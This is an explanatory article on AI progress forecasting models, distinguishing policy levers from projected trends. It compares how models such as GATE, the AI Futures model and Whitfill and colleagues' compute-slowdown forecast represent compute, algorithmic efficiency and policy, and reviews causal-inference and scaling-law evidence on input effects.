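# Levers and trends in AI forecasting models: which variables can be set and which can only be projected

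## Levers, trends and outcomes in a model of AI progress

A forecasting model of AI progress is a set of equations that links what developers put into AI systems, mainly computing power, research and data, to what those systems can do. Forecasters use such models to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, and economists use them to study whether AI could speed up its own development. People can set only some of the variables in these equations. A government could cap the computing power used to train an AI system, but nobody can decide how much research methods will improve next year.

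A **lever** is a variable that affects the outcome and that a named actor can deliberately set or shift. A **trend** is a variable that the forecaster projects from its past growth, without explaining who or what drives it. The **outcome** is what the model predicts, such as capability, automation or economic output. Models also contain **parameters**, which are numbers, such as exponents, that determine how strongly one variable affects another.

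Sorting variables into levers, trends and outcomes matters most to people who have decisions to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models under human direction, argues that officials underuse forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does not learn whether anything she does would change that chance. The report therefore calls for conditional forecasts, which show how a timeline shifts under different investment or policy choices. A modeller can produce these only after working out which variables people can change.

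### The variables

**Training compute** is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train an AI system. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but they warn that figures for systems since 2024 are scarce. **Experimental compute** is what a developer uses for research runs, as opposed to the final training of a released system. One estimate for OpenAI in 2024 puts 90 percent of research and development compute in experiments and 10 percent in final training runs. Some forecasting models also include inference compute, which developers use to run finished systems, because AI agents now do part of the research.

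**Algorithmic efficiency** is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If better methods let a developer match last year's system with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. One simple measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the training compute needed to match the language-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, an OpenAI system from 2019. That requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. The published estimates they collect range from 1.5x a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to 10x for all stages of development. The estimates vary partly because researchers don't observe efficiency directly. They infer it from compute and capability, so an error in either one ends up in the estimate.

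**Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with ten times the chips has the same effective compute as one with methods ten times as efficient. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that capability depends only on effective compute. This assumption is convenient but perhaps too simple, since there is some evidence that new methods help more at frontier scale than at small scale.

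The other inputs are data, research staff and investment. According to estimates in Cunningham and colleagues, staff numbers at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. They found almost no information on what developers spend on data. Investment pays for all the other inputs, and most of it comes from outside investors, who base their decisions more on expected revenue than on current revenue.

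Forecasters often use two outcome measures. The **time horizon** is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons, usually for a 50 percent success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Both measures have known flaws, but forecasters use them because they have nothing better.

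### What a model takes as given, and what people can control

Economists divide the variables in a model into two groups. The modeller supplies the path of an **exogenous variable**, while the model's equations determine the path of an **endogenous variable**. A variable can be exogenous whether or not anyone can control it in the real world.

Koopmans (1950), in *When is an Equation System Complete for Statistical Purposes?*, identified two principles by which economists choose exogenous variables. Under the departmental principle, variables are exogenous if they lie wholly or partly outside economics, and his examples include earthquakes, political events and technological change. Under the causal principle, variables are exogenous if they affect the rest of the system but it affects them little or not at all. Neither principle depends on whether anyone can control the variable, so political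 events count as exogenous under the first even though politicians bring many of them about deliberately. Orcutt (1952), in *Towards Partial Redirection of Econometrics*, complained that those who built models of the American economy at the time chose their exogenous variables for convenience, or from prior knowledge of unstated origin, and never tested the choice.

Calling a variable exogenous or endogenous describes its role in a model and reveals little about the world. Cunningham and colleagues treat training compute as exogenous in their baseline model and hold it fixed. Later in the same paper, they model the same chips and the same companies buying them, but training compute becomes endogenous because AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips.

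Whether anyone can control a variable is a fact about the world, and it cuts across the modeller's label. All four combinations occur:

| | An actor can set it | Nobody can set it directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Exogenous** | Training compute in the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues | Computing power per dollar in the forecast of Whitfill and colleagues |
| **Endogenous** | Training compute in the version where output pays for chips | Time horizon in the model of Whitfill and colleagues |

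Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. That rate results from the work of a whole industry, and no developer or ministry chooses it. Developers can't set time horizon directly either, because they can only buy inputs and then see what horizon results.

The same researchers run a website where anyone can enter a future path for compute and see the resulting time horizons. The visitor is making an **intervention** inside the model, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. The website does not show whether anyone could carry out that intervention with real chips.

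### Instruments, targets and XLRM

The idea of sorting variables by who controls them comes from the theory of economic policy. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked it out around 1950 and credited the foundations to the Norwegian Ragnar Frisch in *A Comment to Guy H. Orcutt, 'Toward Partial Redirection of Econometrics'* (1952). An economist explaining events starts from known tax rates and public spending and solves for employment. In a policy problem, the known and the unknown are swapped, as Tinbergen (1952) put it in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*. The government chooses the level of employment it wants, the target, and solves for the tax rate that would deliver it, the instrument.

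To hit several targets at once, a government generally needs as many instruments as it has targets. Suppose it wants to keep AI capability under some ceiling and also keep investment in the industry growing at a chosen rate. If its only instrument is a cap on training compute, it will miss at least one of these two targets unless it is lucky. Even with a second instrument, it usually cannot handle each target separately, because most instruments affect several targets.

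In his Nobel lecture, *The Use of Models* (1969), Tinbergen also observed that extrapolations of past movements cannot produce turning points. A forecaster who extends a straight line will therefore never predict a slowdown, whatever happens to the chips.

Half a century after Frisch, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND used a related scheme, XLRM, for problems where nobody can put reliable probabilities on the future. Their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* sorts the elements of an analysis into four groups. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which are factors outside the decision-makers' control. L stands for policy levers, which are the near-term actions open to them. R stands for the relationships among the factors, which in practice are the equations and their parameters. M stands for the measures people use to rank the results. "Exogenous" is narrower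 here than in Koopmans, because in XLRM it implies lack of control.

Their test case was environmental, but it carries over well to AI. One of the X factors is the decoupling rate, the pace at which innovation cuts the pollution from each unit of output. The first lever they consider is a pollution tax that speeds up decoupling, so policy can shift the rate of innovation even though nobody sets it directly. Algorithmic efficiency may well be in the same position, with research funding in place of the tax. An undated outline of the drivers of AI progress from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a similar structure. Its main branches are compute, algorithms and data, and regulation sits further down each of them, with export restrictions on chips under compute and immigration rules for researchers under algorithms. The policies officials can set are usually a step or two removed from the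 variables in the model.

### When a variable is a lever

A lever has to meet two conditions: someone can set the variable, and setting it changes the outcome.

Computing power per dollar fails the first test because almost nobody can set it. Variables that fail the second test, because setting them has little effect on progress, are harder to spot. A law that capped the size of final training runs but left experiments alone would limit training compute, and therefore effective compute. But if the 2024 estimate for OpenAI is typical, nine tenths of research compute would fall outside the law, and the experiments that raise efficiency could continue much as before. Training data raises a similar doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite some researchers who expect a shortage of good data to hold AI back, and others who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each unit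 of data. If the second group is right, even a strict, fully enforced rule on training data might slow progress very little.

The size of the effect is measured by an **elasticity**, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If the elasticity is 0.5, cutting the input by one percent lowers the output by about half a percent. If it is zero, the variable is not a lever, no matter how much control someone has over it. Researchers need causal tests to find an elasticity, because two variables can rise together without one affecting the other.

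Whether a variable meets the first condition depends on the actor. A chief executive can set her own company's training budget but has to take her rivals' budgets as given. A legislature can in principle regulate every developer on its territory, but none abroad. For a university researcher, all frontier compute is a trend. RAND's table lists future decision-makers among the X factors, because the choices one person controls are uncertain to others. A company can add to its own research staff within weeks by hiring from a competitor, but this doesn't change the number of researchers in the world.

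The time span matters just as much. In July 2026 OpenAI reported, in a statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer can evidently redirect its existing chips very quickly. It can also switch them off immediately, but adding more takes longer because new chips need capital, buildings and electricity. A single growth rate hides this difference between cutting compute and adding it. RAND researchers say more generally that any lever comes with costs and time lags, and they count the size of both among the uncertainties.

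### A worked example

In an example with invented round numbers, training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 12x a year. If something then halves the growth of training compute on a logarithmic scale, training compute takes two years to grow 4x instead of one, which is 2x a year.

Growth in effective compute depends on what the forecaster assumes about efficiency. If efficiency is an independent trend, it keeps tripling each year, and effective compute grows 2 × 3 = 6x a year. If efficiency responds in proportion to compute, its growth halves on the log scale too, from 3x to the square root of 3, or about 1.7x a year, and effective compute grows about 3.5x a year.

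| | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Share of old log growth | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4x | 3x | 12x | 100% | 2.8 |
| After, efficiency an independent trend | 2x | 3x | 6x | 72% | 3.9 |
| After, efficiency in proportion to compute | 2x | 1.7x | 3.5x | 50% | 5.6 |

The share in the fifth column compares logarithms, because growth factors multiply and their logarithms add. For example, log 6 is 72 percent of log 12. Over four years, effective compute rises about 1,300-fold in the second row and 144-fold in the third, a ninefold difference. Compute slows by the same amount in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from how efficiency is classified. An official weighing a compute cap would think it about twice as powerful based on the third row as on the second.

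Whitfill and colleagues adopt the proportional version, deriving it from a model in which experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic research. They also consider an intermediate case in which the number of researchers limits it too. If compute and staff each accounted for half the growth in efficiency, and new staff kept joining at the previous rate, efficiency would grow about 2.3x a year and effective compute about 4.6x.

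Historical data can barely distinguish between these versions. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model by assuming that research staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency have all recently grown roughly threefold a year. Because all three have grown at about the same rate, a forecaster who treats efficiency as a trend and one who ties it to compute will fit the past equally well, and their forecasts will agree until the growth rate of compute changes.

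## How forecasting models represent each variable

Modellers must choose how to represent each input, including algorithmic efficiency. They can extrapolate it from past data, let the user enter a path for it, compute it from other variables, or model an agent that chooses the best path for some goal. Each choice limits what users can study with the model. For example, if investment is extrapolated from past data, a tax on it cannot change anything in the model.

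### Projected paths and user-entered paths

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from 2023, is a simple early model for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch defines transformative AI as AI that, if widely deployed, would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. One part of the model estimates how much compute such a system would need. The other parts extrapolate algorithmic progress, investment in training, and the amount of compute that money buys. Users can adjust these projections, but changing one doesn't affect the others, so halving the growth of investment doesn't slow algorithmic progress.

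Epoch AI still projects inputs in this way for narrower questions. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses projections of investment and of how developers will spread compute across models to estimate how many notable models will exceed a given threshold. The projected count above 10^26 FLOP rises from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Such counts matter for laws that apply only to models above a compute threshold, which a legislature can choose. In this kind of projection, moving the threshold changes how many models the law covers but not the forecast of what developers will build, even though some developers might train smaller models to stay below the threshold.

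On the website of Whitfill and colleagues, where the user enters the compute path, a change in compute carries over to algorithms.

### Efficiency as a result of research

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, also from 2023, computes algorithmic efficiency instead of projecting it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the method. Davidson divided hardware and software research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. The amount of research done depends on the share of tasks AI has automated and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. A research production equation converts that research effort into software efficiency. The resulting rise in effective compute automates more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

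Davidson's model, with his own settings, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Although the model calculates efficiency from research, its forecast still depends on the numbers fed into it.

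The AI Futures Project's model projects the leading developer's compute and human staff as time series, then computes how far AI automates research and how fast software improves. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

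This model has no separate series for data. Its developers implicitly assume that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. One of them, Eli Lifland, suspects that a shortage of data would slow progress a little. In December 2025 he used his own judgement to move his median for the automated coder from late 2030, the model's result with his settings, to mid-2032, partly for this reason and partly to allow for unknown mistakes.

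*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down how the forecast changed when the December version replaced an older model. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from giving partly automated research a smaller effect. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about one year, including experimental compute, which the older model had left out, added about another, and new parameter estimates added about one more. The developers report that improvements in modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

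However, new evidence has since led Daniel Kokotajlo to move his median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), adds a shortcut that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2x, that the excess over 1x doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The shortcut doesn't include compute, staff or money, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a compute cap. The full model can be used for this because its uplift depends on effective compute.

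The August version also simulates the leading developer's training run, since a company must retrain a model before it benefits from better software. The forecasters say this lets them estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. The compute and staff series still date from December, although Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, now expects more investment than he did then.

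### Investment as a planner's choice

None of these models has a real-world actor decide how much to invest. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, gives that decision to a social planner, an imaginary ruler of the world economy who divides output between present consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. Economists use such planners to work out the best path without describing how companies compete.

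The table compares the role of each variable in four models.

| Variable | Direct Approach | Whitfill and colleagues | AI Futures Model | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Projection | Implied by the compute path | Implied by the compute path | Planner's choice |
| Training compute | Product of two projections | User's path | Projection | Planner's choice |
| Computing power per dollar | Projection | Projection | Part of the compute projection | Result of hardware research |
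| Algorithmic efficiency | Projection | Result, in proportion to compute | Result of research by people and AI | Result of spending on research |
| Research staff | Absent | Absent in the main version | Projection for people, result for AI | Absent; money stands in for it |
| Data | Absent | Absent | In proportion to algorithms | Absent |

The models represent a compute cap differently. Users enter the cap on the website of Whitfill and colleagues, but in the AI Futures Model they have to edit the projected series. In GATE, the cap limits what the planner may do.

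A cap also affects algorithms differently in the two cases. On the website, it directly slows gains in algorithmic efficiency. In GATE, those gains depend on research spending. A cap on training doesn't change how productive that research is, so the gains slow only if the planner decides to spend less on research.

### What the planner controls in GATE

At each moment the planner divides world output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them, and assigns human workers to tasks. Spending cannot exceed what the economy produces, and compute use cannot exceed the existing stock. Within these limits, the planner chooses the path that maximizes a representative household's utility from consumption, giving less weight to later years. In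 the default version, the planner knows in advance how automation will unfold.

Equations determine everything else. The stock of computing hardware, for example, follows

change in stock = (spending on hardware × computing power per dollar) − (wear rate × stock)

where spending is net of adjustment costs. These costs rise with the speed of the build-up, so a rush to buy chips gets less compute for each dollar. Hardware research improves only the chips that the planner has yet to buy. Software research makes every chip more useful, including the old ones.

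The effective compute in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can perform. The compute left for running AI systems determines how many "digital workers" perform them. These workers add to human labour, which raises output and gives the planner more to invest.

The model's parameters include the returns to research, the compute needed for full automation, the household's patience, and how easily one task can replace another. The default value of the last implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the output of the whole economy. Population growth is exogenous, and productivity outside AI stays constant. Users can change the parameters on Epoch's website, but most describe technology or preferences, which no government can set.

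### How policy enters GATE

*GATE* offers three ways to represent policy: a cap on large training runs, a tax on buying hardware, and a "wedge" on research spending. The user, not the planner, sets these policies, and the planner then finds the best path under them.

A cap on training runs in GATE may not correspond to a legal cap, because GATE measures the largest training run in effective compute. Capping that variable holds the system's trained ability fixed, whereas a legal cap on FLOP would still let ability rise as software improved. Extra compute at run time also makes up for some missing training. In one of the paper's examples, using up to 100 times more compute at run time lets a system trained with 10^30 FLOP handle tasks that would otherwise need 10^31 FLOP of training. The model limits how far this substitution can go. Under a lasting cap, AI would eventually stop spreading to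 new tasks, but the planner could keep adding digital workers for tasks AI already performs.

The hardware tax makes chips more expensive relative to research. The planner can respond by moving money into software, which raises the value of the chips already in place. The tax may therefore slow growth in effective compute by a smaller percentage than growth in computing hardware.

The wedge, ξ, is a number that makes the planner undervalue research. If ξ is 10, the planner acts as though only a tenth of the money spent on research had any effect, and so spends less on it. Epoch introduced the wedge to imitate real companies, which capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries because others learn from them. Users can also treat it as policy, with a lower ξ representing a research subsidy and a higher one a tax. Lowering ξ from 10 to 5 could therefore mean either that companies capture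 more of the gains than the user had thought or that a government has started to subsidise their research, and the model produces the same path in both cases.

### Why the planner's path is not a forecast

A planner's best path matches the behaviour of competing companies only under strong conditions, which the economist Ben Golub set out in a review for Epoch AI. Markets must be sufficiently complete, and research by one company must have no uncompensated effects on others. AI development doesn't fit these conditions well. *GATE* acknowledges that its model leaves out market power and strategic behaviour, such as a developer's decision to hold back a new capability or rush it out. The model also contains no wages, prices or interest rates that researchers could check against real ones.

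It is unclear whether real companies would invest more or less in research than the planner. Epoch expects them to invest less, because they capture only part of the benefit. Golub pointed out that they might invest more, because when the winner takes nearly the whole market, a company has reason to overspend now for a better chance at monopoly profits later. Companies also ignore some of the harm that AI could do, including political instability and loss of control over weapons, so slower research might be better for society. Golub urged researchers to run the model with various taxes and subsidies, and called this the easiest way to extend the work.

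The planner's path can be far from actual behaviour. In the default results, the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI, according to Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025). Epoch called this unrealistic and advised readers to treat the results as qualitative.

The default settings also produce world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, each put the chance of such growth at around one in a thousand before considering the paper's argument. Benzell noted that it would require output per person to jump in nearly every line of work, including cleaning and mining by hand. Both saw little justification for the model's assumed curve that converts effective compute into automated tasks, or for its assumption that AI has already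 automated 10 percent of tasks. Benzell also objected to using a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, which treats trimming hedges and driving a bus like any other pair. Fradkin replied that macroeconomists make such assumptions all the time, but agreed that this one matters a great deal here.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch's Potlogea and Ho (2025) accept the criticism of the growth figure and call 23 percent in 2027 extremely unlikely. They defend the broader finding by switching on three optional features together: the research wedge, uncertainty among investors about how much AI can automate, and a rule that workers who lose their tasks cannot move to others. Even then, when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, the model gives 12 percent growth, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the last century. They hesitate to add more features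 that slow growth, since a modeller who keeps adding them may be forcing the answer she expected.

The same features affect investment much less than one might expect. Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's best investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, compared with $500 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's large infrastructure project. A research wedge of 10 barely changes this first-year figure, perhaps because the wedge applies to research and not to spending on chips. Adding investor uncertainty lowers the figure to about 15 percent of output.

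Potlogea and Ho take the remaining gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they allow that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems more likely, because the model's huge investment helps to produce the growth rates that Potlogea and Ho reject. Projecting investment from its past growth would have started the model near the actual level of spending.

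GATE is more useful for comparing scenarios than for dating events. Epoch AI's documentation describes the outputs as forecasts conditional on the user's assumptions, not Epoch's own expectations. It also warns that the numerical solver can make errors, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. Anyone testing a policy should do the same, since a small difference between two runs might come from the solver rather than the policy.

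### How climate models separate policy from drivers

Climate economists who build integrated assessment models separate policy from background assumptions more carefully than AI forecasters do. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, an association of research groups, maintains reference cards for many of these models. Each card lists population, income and productivity under socio-economic drivers, and lists carbon taxes, emission caps and efficiency standards separately under policy. Readers can therefore see which policies a model can represent before looking at its results.

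Climate modellers also interpret the planner's choices differently. In DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus, the planner chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions, while the modeller supplies the paths of population and productivity. Nordhaus presents the planner's choices as the best policy and compares the result with a baseline in which governments do little about emissions. The difference between the two runs indicates what policy could achieve.

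GATE has no such baseline, so its default path has to show both what society should do and roughly what companies will do. A second run in which investment follows its observed trend would separate these uses. Modellers could then apply caps and taxes to a path close to current behaviour.

### Expert forecasts and conditional questions

Surveys and prediction markets produce forecasts without an explicit model, so they have no list of inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also shifted substantially depending on whether respondents gave the probability of AGI by a given year or the year for a given probability. An aggregate of forecasts from two platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030.

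People who forecast when AGI will arrive have to guess what governments and companies will do, and readers can't recover that guess from the final number. Suppose, with invented figures, that one forecaster sees a 30 percent chance of a strict compute cap. She gives AGI by 2030 a 10 percent chance with the cap and a 50 percent chance without it, so her overall forecast is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 50, or 38 percent. A second forecaster agrees about the 10 percent but thinks the cap has a 60 percent chance and that AGI has an 80 percent chance without it. His overall forecast is also 38 percent. An official who saw only the overall forecasts could not tell that the first forecaster expects the cap to lower the chance of AGI by 40 percentage points and the second expects it to lower the chance by 70.

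The conditional questions that RAND recommends avoid this problem, because forecasters give one probability for each policy and don't also have to predict politics.

Such questions need careful wording, because learning that a government adopted a cap is different from imposing one. Governments may be more likely to adopt caps when AI is advancing unusually fast, so forecasters could give AGI a higher probability in worlds with a cap than in worlds without one, even if they believe that caps slow AI down. A policy question should therefore ask what would happen with and without an imposed cap, given the same state of AI up to that point.

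Since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project has assumed in all its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it. Its earlier documents implied that the forecast dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had given this little thought, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group considers forecasts made under the new assumption more informative than guesses about how likely various slowdowns are.

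The condition makes the forecasts easier to combine with a policy scenario, but they still depend on some human decisions. The compute series depends on how much investors will pay for data centres, which is an economic limit and only partly a technical one. To estimate when the automated coder will actually arrive, a reader must also estimate how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

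## How researchers test whether changing an input changes AI progress

To estimate what a slowdown would do, a forecaster needs to know how strongly each input affects progress. Past growth rates are a poor guide to this, because research staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency have all grown at about the same pace. Much else has grown at a similar pace, including the world's total AI computing capacity (about 3.3x a year) and AI companies' revenue (about 3x a year), according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues.

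With growth measured in logarithms, a forecaster could write

growth in efficiency = a × growth in compute + b × growth in staff

If all three grow at exactly the same rate, any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. But freezing compute would stop algorithmic progress if a is 1 and have no effect on it if a is 0.

Training and experimental compute raise the same difficulty. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the two grow in proportion. They also derive a correction for when one grows faster, but its size depends on the returns to experimental compute, which researchers can't estimate from a shared trend.

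### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this problem, described in his book *Causality* (2000). P(progress | compute = x) is the chance of progress among cases where compute happens to equal x. P(progress | do(compute = x)) is the chance of progress if someone sets compute to x. The do operator removes whatever normally determines compute, such as the mood of investors, and leaves the rest of the system alone. A legislator considering a cap on compute needs the second probability, but watching the industry reveals the first.

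The two can differ a lot. In an invented example, half of 100 companies have large research staffs, including 40 of the 50 that do large training runs but only 10 of the 50 that do small ones. The chance that a company makes a major advance in a year is as follows.

| | Large staff | Small staff |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 70% | 50% |
| Small training run | 50% | 30% |

An observer sees advances at 66 percent of the companies with large runs and 34 percent of those with small runs, a gap of 32 points. But if someone assigned the runs without regard to staff, the figures would be 60 and 40 percent. The true effect of a large run is 20 points, and the other 12 come from the extra researchers. In symbols, with z for staff,

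P(progress | do(x)) = Σ P(progress | x, z) × P(z)

whereas the observer's figure weights each group by P(z | x), the staff sizes that happen to accompany x.

Researchers can make this correction only if they have measured z and some companies combine large runs with small staffs, which hardly any frontier developer does. The methods below work around this problem and are listed from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

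### Controlled training runs

Researchers can see the effect of changing an input by setting it themselves. AI developers can run such experiments on training compute, at least on a small scale. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (fragments of text). They then measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token.

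One part of "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so within a budget a larger model has to train on less text. As model size increased within each budget, loss fell and then rose again, and the size with the lowest loss was the best for that budget. The best size and the best amount of text both grew roughly with the square root of compute.

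Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer in 2020, also from controlled runs. They advised using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. But they had used the same learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the training steps over time, for runs of every length. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this overstated the loss of short runs and helped tilt the result towards larger models. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), later researchers traced much of the disagreement to other details, including which weights to count. The measured effect of an input therefore depends on the experimenters' other settings, which may be poorly chosen.

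To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute budget as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. That budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including the exam-style benchmark MMLU, where it scored more than 7 points higher.

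They also fitted a formula to the runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and by the limited amount of text.

The experiment held up better than the formula fitted to its results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered about 240 of the runs from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula.

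| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per weight, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

Chinchilla used 20 tokens per weight, so the original formula was inconsistent with its creators' own model. The original team confirmed that this happened because they had averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, and the fitting program stopped too early. The same fault produced very narrow confidence intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

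With the new coefficients, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's reducible loss, the part above E, is 14 percent lower than Gopher's. The formula also implies that if a developer divides the budget well, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34 percent under the new fit and 30 percent under the old one.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its advice about how to divide a compute budget. Extrapolation is much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for every version of the formula that fitted at least as well as the standard method's answer. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the versions that disagreed most differed in the compute needed to reach a target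 loss by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

Part of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard fits were 2 to 180 percent worse than the best possible fit. Better fitting wouldn't eliminate the spread, because on artificial data, two curves within 1 percent of the best fit still differed 75-fold in required compute. Anyone who uses small runs to predict the effect of frontier compute should therefore report the whole range of good fits.

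Loss is also only an indirect measure of capability, which is what forecasters care about. Comparing the capabilities of large and small models from the same family is more direct, though developers publish less about reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, than about the first stage. More importantly, a controlled run holds methods fixed, so it measures how training compute improves a model built with today's algorithms. It doesn't measure how compute used for experiments helps researchers find better algorithms.

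### Changes in relative prices

To study that second effect, economists look at what companies do when prices change. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily a developer can replace research compute with researchers. If the two are good substitutes, a company under a cap on research compute can make up for much of the lost compute by hiring more researchers or using AI systems as researchers. If they are complements, the extra researchers can do little without more compute.

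The measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes; below 1, complements; and at 0 the company needs them in fixed proportions. With K for research compute, H for staff, w for wages and r for the price of compute, the equation to estimate is

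ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Whitfill and Wu assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024, a total of 27 company-years, and allowed for permanent differences between the companies. They estimated σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, doubling wages relative to the price of compute would raise compute per researcher sixfold.

Then they changed one assumption. Perhaps researchers don't need raw compute so much as experiments near the scale of the company's best model, which get more expensive as that model grows. This version counts research compute in units of training compute, T, and the equation becomes

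ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T)

The estimate of σ was now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

Both answers come from the same history. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as one would expect if the two were substitutes. But near-frontier experiments got more expensive relative to researchers, because frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a rising share on experiments, which suggests that experiments and researchers are complements.

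Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed σ, and σ changed enormously. The first version is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, its σ fell from above 1 to 0.89, though they describe this result as qualitatively similar.

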